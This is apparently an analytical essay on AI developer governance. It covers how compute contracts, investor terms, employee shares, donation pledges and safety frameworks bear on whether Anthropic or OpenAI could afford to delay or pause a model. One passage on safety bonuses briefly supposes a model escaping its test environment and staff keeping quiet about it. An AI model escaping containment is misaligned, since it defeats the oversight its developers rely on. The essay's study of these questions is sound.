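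Safety is probably only one reason for these limits. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, and competition regulators scrutinize a deal more closely when it gives one competitor votes or a board seat in another. An investor that wants to avoid a long investigation therefore has its own reasons to accept shares without votes. Britain's regulator examined both companies' investments in 2024 and allowed them.

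A partner without a vote or a board seat cannot elect directors who would release a delayed model, and it may not learn of the delay until later. But its financial interest stays the same. At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth roughly eight times what it had invested, and that stake would lose value along with other investors' if a delay went badly.

A partner that supplies Anthropic can put pressure on it without voting. Mint reports that Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the company told investors that these partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut off or repriced its computing power. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing, in $5 billion installments, as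 Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. If a pause made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose access to that money.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

In its first deal with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI limited Microsoft's commercial rights to models that fell short of AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

The clause kept the technology that OpenAI thought most important away from its largest investor, Microsoft. It was less useful as a safety measure, because OpenAI defines AGI by how much valuable work a system can do, and a model could be dangerous well before it met that definition. The clause also gave both companies a financial interest in whether AGI was declared, since a declaration would end Microsoft's access. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI during a negotiation, and Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute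 any such declaration.

The two companies dismantled the clause in two steps. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if one of them was AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research, which would otherwise end in 2030, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, reportedly 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power, but the limits were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

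In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 at the same rate, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison concluded from those words that the clause was dead. In exchange, Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, and OpenAI can now sell its products through other cloud companies (Microsoft, 2026).

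The change may have been useful because OpenAI's directors can now ask whether they have built AGI without billions of dollars in payments to Microsoft depending on the answer. But they gave up the only term that would have kept AGI from a commercial partner. Microsoft's rights include the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. If those rights cover a model that OpenAI's safety committee is holding back, the committee may need Microsoft's cooperation as well as OpenAI's.

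The revenue share itself is a fairly harmless way to pay an investor, because the payment falls with income. If a delay costs OpenAI $5 billion in sales, it owes Microsoft $1 billion less. OpenAI also promised in the October deal to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and that obligation does not shrink when sales fall. Anthropic has made many similar promises.

### Payments that a delay does not stop

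A company that cannot pay its lenders and suppliers during a delay can lose its computers or, like the student lender MPower, end up handing control to its creditors.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon shows how strict the terms can be. If Anthropic spends less than the $110 billion minimum by April 2036, it must pay the difference, and it cannot cancel unless Amazon seriously breaks the contract. If the minimum applies only to the whole ten years, a six-month delay would do little harm by itself, since Anthropic could make up the spending later. A permanent decision to build smaller models would be much more expensive.

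Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the prospectus to list which deals Anthropic can leave. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts and the Broadcom leases are nearly impossible to break. The main exception is the SpaceXAI contract, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. However, SpaceXAI is a competitor and could use the same right to take the chips away.

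Anthropic also has debt. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its riskier debt seems to trade at a yield of about 8.5%, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, each $10 billion of new borrowing would cost $850 million a year in interest. Some of its debt is in convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. These lenders gain when the share price rises, so their interests are closer to stockholders' than a bank's would be.

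### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Press estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from $450 billion to more than $800 billion. The totals differ mainly because they include different things and because the journalists had seen different drafts of the prospectus.

The lowest figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). It covers cloud agreements, apparently including SpaceXAI's, but not the $161 billion of Broadcom leases. Adding the leases gives about $611 billion, which matches the "over $600 billion" in the same article. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) repeats a Fortune total that combines signed agreements with capacity Anthropic only expects to buy.

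| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, via Asianet Newsable | Cloud agreements, without the Broadcom leases |
| $518 billion | Reuters, via CNA | Six partners in an earlier draft, when the SpaceXAI deal was worth up to $84.5 billion |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, via UA.News | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity expected in 2028–2031 |
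| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal with a stated amount in the public prospectus, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Purchase commitments and leases |

The last figure is the best because Anthropic supplied it, on November 2, after leaving the total blank in its first public version. It excludes the $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more Google chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Including them brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

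The deals Anthropic has named account for about $640 billion of the $895.4 billion. Part of the rest may be data center leases, which Anthropic began signing around the end of September. UA.News puts the payments under one five-year lease at $125.2 billion.

For a safety decision, the due dates matter more than the total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The $447.5 billion measures something different from the Journal's $450 billion. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

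Anthropic has about $237 billion to cover these payments, enough for more than three years at the first year's rate. On June 30 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Three months later the total was almost the same, at $131.8 billion. The public share sale added about $79.4 billion to that after costs, and the private sale added another $26 billion.

### A six-month delay

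The third-quarter figures, combined with some assumptions, give a rough estimate of how much it would hurt Anthropic to hold back its next model for six months.

This estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps selling its existing models and that half of the $69.8 billion due within a year, or $34.9 billion, falls due in the six months. Its third-quarter operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Excluding $10 billion for computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge leaves $5.5 billion for salaries and everything else, or $11 billion over six months. The bills would then total about $46 billion, while sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in $33.9 billion.

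| Sales during the delay | Income | Shortfall | Share of $237 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the third-quarter level | $33.9 billion | $12 billion | 5% |
| Fall by a quarter | $25.4 billion | $21 billion | 9% |
| Fall by half | $17 billion | $29 billion | 12% |
| Stop completely | Nothing | $46 billion | 19% |

Anthropic could pay for the delay in every case. The estimate could easily be wrong by several billion dollars, because it leaves out interest and taxes and the payments will not arrive evenly. If the $69.8 billion does not include SpaceXAI's charges, they could add as much as $18.6 billion (six months at $3.1 billion a month), which would still leave most of the cash.

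The shortfall measures whether Anthropic could survive the delay, but stockholders would care more about lost sales. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, keeping it flat for six months would lose about $11 billion. At the third quarter's actual growth of 47%, the loss would be nearly $28 billion. The cost could look far larger in the stock market, where a 10% fall from the offer price would erase about $110 billion of value.

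Pausing training might cost less in the short run than delaying a finished model. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took up at most 27% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it has. During a pause in training, it could therefore use some of the idle chips to sell them more access to Claude, and the revenue would cover part of what it owes under contracts it cannot cancel. This would work until customers began leaving for better models.

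A long pause would be harder to fund, because the bills grow. After the first year, the payments due by the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. If Anthropic's sales fell by half and stayed there, its $237 billion would last a little under three years. Well before then, it would have to ask investors for more money, and they could attach conditions, as OpenAI's did. Canceling the SpaceXAI contract would save up to $3.1 billion a month and make the money last somewhat longer, but Anthropic might not get the chips back when it wanted to resume training.

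## How do employees' shares and expectations affect a safety decision?

A developer that delays a model needs its staff to stay, as well as enough money to pay its bills. Amazon and Google have signed long contracts with Anthropic, but its engineers can resign at any time and join a rival. Many also own shares that could lose value if the next model is late. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and, under pressure from staff, took him back five days later.

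### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's nonprofit board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of its six directors had voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chairman and quit the same day. The directors gave the staff no examples of what Altman had said or concealed.

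Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the talks failed, and the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, and it promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

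Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Time attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, "who held valuable equity in the company".

Employees had been about to sell some of that equity to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. After the dismissal in November 2023, outside investors began pulling out of such purchases and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Leaving dilution aside, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation sold for almost $2.8 million.

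### What the directors said under oath

Several of the people involved testified in *Musk v. Altman* in spring 2026. Toner said the board had "no one single cause" for dismissing Altman, CBS News reported. She described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year.

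ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings". He said the board had invited him back and he returned because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

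The testimony also suggests that the employees' revolt had causes other than a wish to protect their money. McCauley said the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account is secondhand, but it suggests that the dismissed leaders helped organize the revolt. Sutskever said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

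People still dispute how much safety had to do with the dismissal. Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development.

McCauley's testimony shows why that distinction may be too simple. She said the board doubted both that it could trust what Altman told it and that it was exercising meaningful oversight, just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A part-time board that cannot rely on its chief executive's account of a safety test has a safety problem, even if it has no objection to any particular model.

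Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board could accept such conduct. But Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his job was to assume the facts and give an opinion on them.

The directors in 2023 were not trying to delay a model, so the episode is much better evidence of how staff react to a costly decision that nobody has explained to them than of how they would react to a delay.

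### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses these events to support its argument about superstakeholders, the employees and business partners with large stakes in a company's future profits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to stop stockholders from pushing the board toward profit.
2. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power. It cannot pay for all of this in cash, and banks rarely lend to startups, so it pays partly in shares.
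3. Shares change what people want. An employee who earns only a salary prefers a stable employer, while one with shares can gain hugely from a success and will accept more risk to get it.
4. Employees and suppliers have more leverage than ordinary stockholders, because the company cannot operate without them.
5. Neither company's structure counterbalances this group.

A board can therefore face overwhelming pressure to choose profit without a single investor casting a vote.

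The best evidence that employees have leverage over a board comes from OpenAI in 2023. Its directors did not answer to stockholders, but they still had to give in when staff threatened to leave. Altman had said in an interview earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. The staff's threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Without that offer, each employee would have had to find a new job alone, without knowing how many colleagues would also leave. Staff may therefore have less power when no rich partner is ready to hire them all.

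The claim about scarce cash fits Anthropic less well than it did when the chapter appeared in 2025. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Paying each of them an extra $1 million a year in cash would cost $5.3 billion annually, a little over 2% of the roughly $237 billion the company had after going public. Anthropic could therefore afford to rely less on shares to pay new recruits, but its existing employees would still own the shares they already have.

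Anthropic's staff can threaten to leave just as OpenAI's did, and a rival could offer them jobs. Time reports that in November 2023 the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent a weekend assuring investors and customers that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Dario Amodei credited Anthropic's "checks and balances" for this protection, but these govern who elects the directors and what the directors must consider, not whether staff can threaten to leave.

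### Motives other than money

OpenAI's employees had reasons to sign the letter besides their shares. The board had not explained itself, and the signatories accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". An employee who had no shares but believed that OpenAI's work was good for the world could have signed for that reason. Others were loyal to Altman or didn't want to stay after their colleagues had left. All of these motives, like the shares, gave employees a reason to sign, so nobody can tell from the signatures how much each one mattered.

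Cases in which an employee's financial interest conflicts with their conscience are more informative. Sutskever voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive when doing so endangered the value of his own stake, which he put at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to ABC7 News. He reversed his position within days. He told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", which could explain both decisions, though the reversal also protected his stake.

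Other employees left OpenAI over safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead its alignment research, quit in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified, according to The Mendocino Voice, that she left after learning in late 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. She could have looked for another job inside OpenAI, but saw none that would let her do the work she cared about.

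These people show that employees with shares do not always put profit first. But relying on staff to protect safety has a weakness, because people who resign on principle lose their influence over the next decision. If the most cautious employees leave after each dispute, the remaining staff will probably be more willing to take risks, even if nobody changes their mind.

The superstakeholder argument therefore seems right, but in a weaker form than the chapter gives it. Large shareholdings make employees more likely to resist a costly safety decision, especially when it surprises them and threatens a payout they are about to receive. A company can address both the surprise and the payout in advance.

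### Telling recruits about delays

OpenAI had warned its employees that its mission might cost them the value of their shares, a warning Karnofsky later recommended. In 2023, about nine in ten of them still threatened to leave.

Written warnings did poorly here, but this was not quite a fair test, because the employees had agreed to accept losses for the sake of the mission and nobody had shown them that dismissing Altman served it. A more useful warning would describe the likely event. For example, a company could tell employees in their offer letters that it may hold back a finished model for a year, that the share price may fall when it does, and that nobody's bonus will depend on a release date. When the delay comes, the board would still need to tell staff as much as it safely can about what the tests found.

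Recruits can also read the warnings that Anthropic gives its investors. In the draft prospectus quoted by The Straits Times, the company said it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. An engineer who joins after reading this already knows that Anthropic gives up some profitable products. But it is easier to give up a product nobody has built than to hold back one that the staff have just spent months finishing.

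Candor of this kind may drive away recruits who care mostly about money, which is partly its purpose. But as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges, people who doubt the warnings about AI can go to a less careful company that pays more, which gives that company more talent.

### Share sales that do not wait for a launch

At a private company, employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. If the sale is scheduled for just after a big release, delaying the release also delays the money employees may need to buy a house or pay off a debt. The company can avoid this by holding sales on fixed dates, whether or not a release is delayed.

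Anthropic let its staff sell shares several times while it was private. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20% of each person's shares, to a limit of $2 million, from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that the price matched the company's latest funding round. An employee with $5 million in shares could take out $1 million, which would make a safety delay much less frightening, but the other $4 million would still depend on the company's prospects.

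Employees who sold shares early as a precaution have also given up a lot of money. The prices below come from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, except the last, which is the offer price in November. All are adjusted for a later share split.

| Date | Price per share | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $561,000 |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $1.41 million |
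| February 2026 | $25.91 | $2.59 million |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $5.89 million |
| November 2026 | $83 | $8.3 million |

Employees who sold shares for $25.91 each in a sale Anthropic arranged in April 2026 received less than a third of what the same shares sold for seven months later. An employee who saw this will be reluctant to sell the next time. Employees also have more to lose now. If a delay lowers the share price by 10%, an owner of 100,000 shares loses $830,000, more than the whole holding was worth in March 2025.

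The seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the public offering, according to Financial Express. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $280 million, for a total of just under $2 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total paid to all existing holders who sold at about $2 billion, so the rest of the staff can have sold very little in the offering itself.

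A stock market listing should make it easier for employees to sell their shares once any initial restrictions end. But insider-trading law generally forbids people to sell while they know important facts that the public does not. The engineers and safety researchers who first learn of a serious delay would have to hold their shares until the company announced it. US rules partly address this by letting employees set up a written plan, at a time when they have no such information, under which a broker sells their shares on a fixed schedule. A developer could encourage everyone involved in release decisions to have one.

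### Paying people for safety

A company could keep the link between pay and profit and tie pay to safety as well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers performance share units, awards in which the number of shares an employee receives depends on results, usually over three years. An AI developer could award more shares if it met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not.

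When pay depends on safety, it is hard to decide who should measure safety and how. Companies already tie some executives' pay to social and environmental goals, and research cited in the chapter found that the executives nearly always reach them. A board under pressure could set easy safety goals too. The chapter suggests that an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust would be more reliable. Timing is a harder problem, because a researcher may contribute this year to a system that causes harm ten years later, and few recruits would accept a job that made them wait ten years for their pay.

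Bonuses for avoiding accidents could also encourage employees to hide them. If everyone on a team loses shares when someone reports that a model has escaped its test environment, the person who noticed has a reason to keep quiet. Rewarding thorough testing and prompt reporting would be safer, since employees could then earn the bonus by finding a problem.

The chapter also discusses paying staff in cash borrowed from lenders who care about the mission. One type of bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed them to do it. The chapter's main objection is that startups cannot reach members of the public who might buy such bonds. Anthropic can now reach them because it is a listed company, but it would still have to find buyers for bonds that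 may never be repaid.

### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), or 80% of their personal Anthropic equity, according to The Straits Times, which cites the draft prospectus.

A founder with a stake of about $20 billion loses $2 billion if the share price falls 10%. If the founder has pledged 80% of the stake to charity, the charities bear $1.6 billion of that loss and the founder bears $400 million. The founder still has $3.6 billion and will not live any differently, so the selfish reason to oppose a delay is much weaker than it first appears.

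The charitable reason may be stronger. GiveWell has estimated that its most effective charities save a life for about $5,000, and at that price $1.6 billion would save 320,000 lives. A founder who takes the pledge seriously could feel worse about losing that money than a selfish billionaire would, because a billionaire has little left to buy for himself, while the money could still help many other people.

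A sincere donor also has a reason to care about harm the company might do to other people, which an ordinary investor's return does not reflect. In the invented example at the start, a delay cost $3 billion and prevented $10 billion of expected damage. Donors who wanted to do the most good would count both figures and choose the delay. But if they thought the risk was a tenth as large, they would count only $1 billion of benefit and release the model, believing that this helped the world. The pledge therefore makes the decision depend less on personal greed and more on the founders' beliefs about risk.

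Once a charity sells its donated shares and diversifies, neither the charity nor the good its donor hopes to do depends on Anthropic's success. Until then, whether the shares are only pledged or already donated, a delay reduces what the charity can spend.

A shareholder can give shares away and keep the right to vote them. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei has the permanent right to vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants. This is a fairly good position for someone making a safety decision, because he can vote the shares but can't spend the money they are worth.

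### Votes for employees who give

Anthropic also encourages its employees to donate shares to charity. For staff who received their offer letters on or after May 17, 2024, it adds one non-voting share for every share they give. Protos reports that donations in August 2026 led to a matching gift of about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion. Matching doubles the number of shares charities receive, so it also doubles their loss if the share price falls before they sell.

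The company also gives influence to employees who pledge shares to charity, since Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged. On Mowshowitz's reading, those votes could help the founders overrule the Trust.

Class E shares are one answer to the superstakeholder problem. Ordinary shares give the most votes to the people who will make the most money, while Class E gives votes for shares whose owners have promised not to keep the proceeds. An employee who has given up a fortune is probably more committed to the mission than one who has given up nothing, and the pledge is costly enough to be hard to fake.

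But an employee's votes depend on the number of shares they pledge, not the fraction. Suppose one employee owns a million shares and pledges 300,000, while another owns 50,000 and pledges them all. The first gets about six times as many votes and still has 700,000 shares at stake, worth $58 million at the offer price. Early employees tend to own the most shares, so they can probably gain the most influence. If Anthropic wanted the votes to go to people with little to lose from a delay, it could base them on the fraction of shares each employee pledged, or subtract the shares they kept from the number they pledged.

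### Freedom to criticize after leaving

Shares can also give a company power over its employees. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticizing the company and from revealing that the ban existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

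Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents he had signed that gave the company such powers. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees that it was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism.

The company did not need to take anyone's shares for the threat to work. Former employees of a private company also depend on the company to let them take part in share sales. A safety researcher who had seen something worrying could have decided that speaking about it was not worth risking several million dollars. The public, and perhaps the board, would then have heard less about the risks from the people who understood them best.

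A smaller dispute followed within weeks, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and to keep those agreements secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered that such terms had been standard in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but that the company had never tied them to earned shares. He said Anthropic was removing the terms because they conflicted with its mission, and that anyone who had signed was free to say so.

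McCandlish also promised that the company would not enforce the old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. That is a better response than OpenAI's first one, and the company's original practice was also milder than OpenAI's. Still, former employees who want to criticize the company's lobbying or its treatment of staff would have to decide whether their complaint counts as a safety concern, and they wouldn't have to if the company released them from the agreements in writing.

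### Protected channels for concerns

A developer's current employees need a way to raise safety concerns before a release, preferably with people who can stop it. Outsiders still do not know, for example, whether anyone told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. A direct line to the committee would let employees bypass a manager who wanted to keep a launch on schedule. Anthropic's trustees could also benefit from a direct line to employees.

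California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

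Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

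The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a sales product who discovers something alarming may fall outside it. It also does not cover employees who go to the press. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. A quarterly summary could reach the directors well after a model has gone on sale, so a company that wants its board to hear about problems in time has to do more than the act requires.

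Legal protection also cannot keep whistleblowers from losing money when their reports are correct. If a report leads to a long delay, the whistleblower's own shares may lose value along with everyone else's, and colleagues may guess who made the report. Regular share sales would make the financial loss easier to bear.

### When staff ask for caution

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging caution, even though caution could cost them money as shareholders. This is the clearest evidence that employees do not always push for speed.

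The public letter signed by 1,100 employees is still weaker evidence than the 2023 letter was for the other side. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign. The 1,100 worked for more than one developer, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff that autumn. Signing a public letter is also much easier than accepting a delay to a model one has helped build.

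Employees may also be more willing to support a slowdown across the industry than one at their own company alone, because no rival gets ahead while they wait. Anthropic's leaders seem to take a similar view, judging by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. If one developer had to stop alone, its board could not assume that employees who had signed the letter would accept the losses. But the board would have a better chance of persuading them than OpenAI's directors had in 2023, if it explained why it was stopping.

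## Which rules say when to stop, and do they survive competition?

A board that holds back a model can persuade its staff and investors more easily if it is following a rule it published before anyone knew what the delay would cost. Without a rule, the directors have to justify every delay from scratch, when the finance team can calculate the cost but the safety team can only guess how much the delay lowers the risk. With a rule, the directors don't need that guess. They only have to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are ready.

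Developers put such rules in safety frameworks, their written policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, delays or pauses.

### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule requires a company to choose a capability to measure, a threshold at which it will act, and a safeguard it must have before it goes further. The company also has to decide who judges whether those conditions are met and who can change the rule. For example, it could promise not to release any model that can guide a science undergraduate through making a nerve agent until outside testers have tried for a month to get past its filters and failed. That promise would offer little protection if the chief executive could change it just before a launch.

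Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all cover AI that can automate AI research. The worry is that models could then improve faster than people can check them.

| Part of the rule | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | "Critical" level: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
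| Safeguard | A list of security, monitoring and testing projects, and a published risk report | No further development until adequate safeguards exist | A written case that the model is safe, and tighter security |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the SSC can overrule it | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can change the rule | The board, after consulting the Trust | Management, on the same group's advice | The company |

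Only OpenAI's rule plainly requires the company to stop. All three thresholds are hard to measure, and the company that wants to sell a model has its own staff decide whether the model has crossed one. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

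Anthropic has since narrowed that threshold. Suppose human-driven progress slows by half and AI makes up the difference, so models improve as fast as before. Under the July version, this would not cross the threshold, even though AI would be doing half the work. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might simply continue. The distinction is sensible, but it means AI could take over much of Anthropic's research without triggering the rule.

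Anthropic's executives normally approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the Trust. But if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are imposing the same risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto, which they otherwise lack. The executives oversee the report, though, so they can influence how heavily it relies on that argument. The board could also remove this requirement after consulting the trustees, even if they disagreed.

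### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more capable models. If models became too capable for the existing safeguards, the company would have to pause.

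By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy, five of them that year. In October 2024 it extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped a fixed safety margin that it did not know how to calculate. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

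Two months later, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It made that change eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each revision, and some revisions made the policy stricter. For example, the October 2024 version added a threshold for AI research, and an April 2026 version let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report. Still, the policy constrains the company only weakly if the company can redefine a requirement the week before it applies.

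The largest change came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also sets itself safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

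Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which no developer acting alone can bring about the result they would all prefer. It wrote that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

Critics answered that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that in 2023. They had read the old policy as a clear statement of when the company would pause, regardless of rivals. They are mostly right, but from October 2024 a little-noticed exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without comparable protections, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk.

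The timing of the change supports both sides. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to. But a company that expects to break a promise in a crisis is more honest if it withdraws the promise beforehand. Either way, employees, customers and lawmakers who had relied on the 2023 commitment learned that Anthropic's board could remove it without anyone else's consent.

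### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

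In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with California law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found the newer one weaker in several ways:

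- The Preparedness Framework calls for further development to stop at the Critical level, while the newer document omits this.
- OpenAI commits in the older document to having outsiders evaluate its models and safeguards. In the newer one, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".
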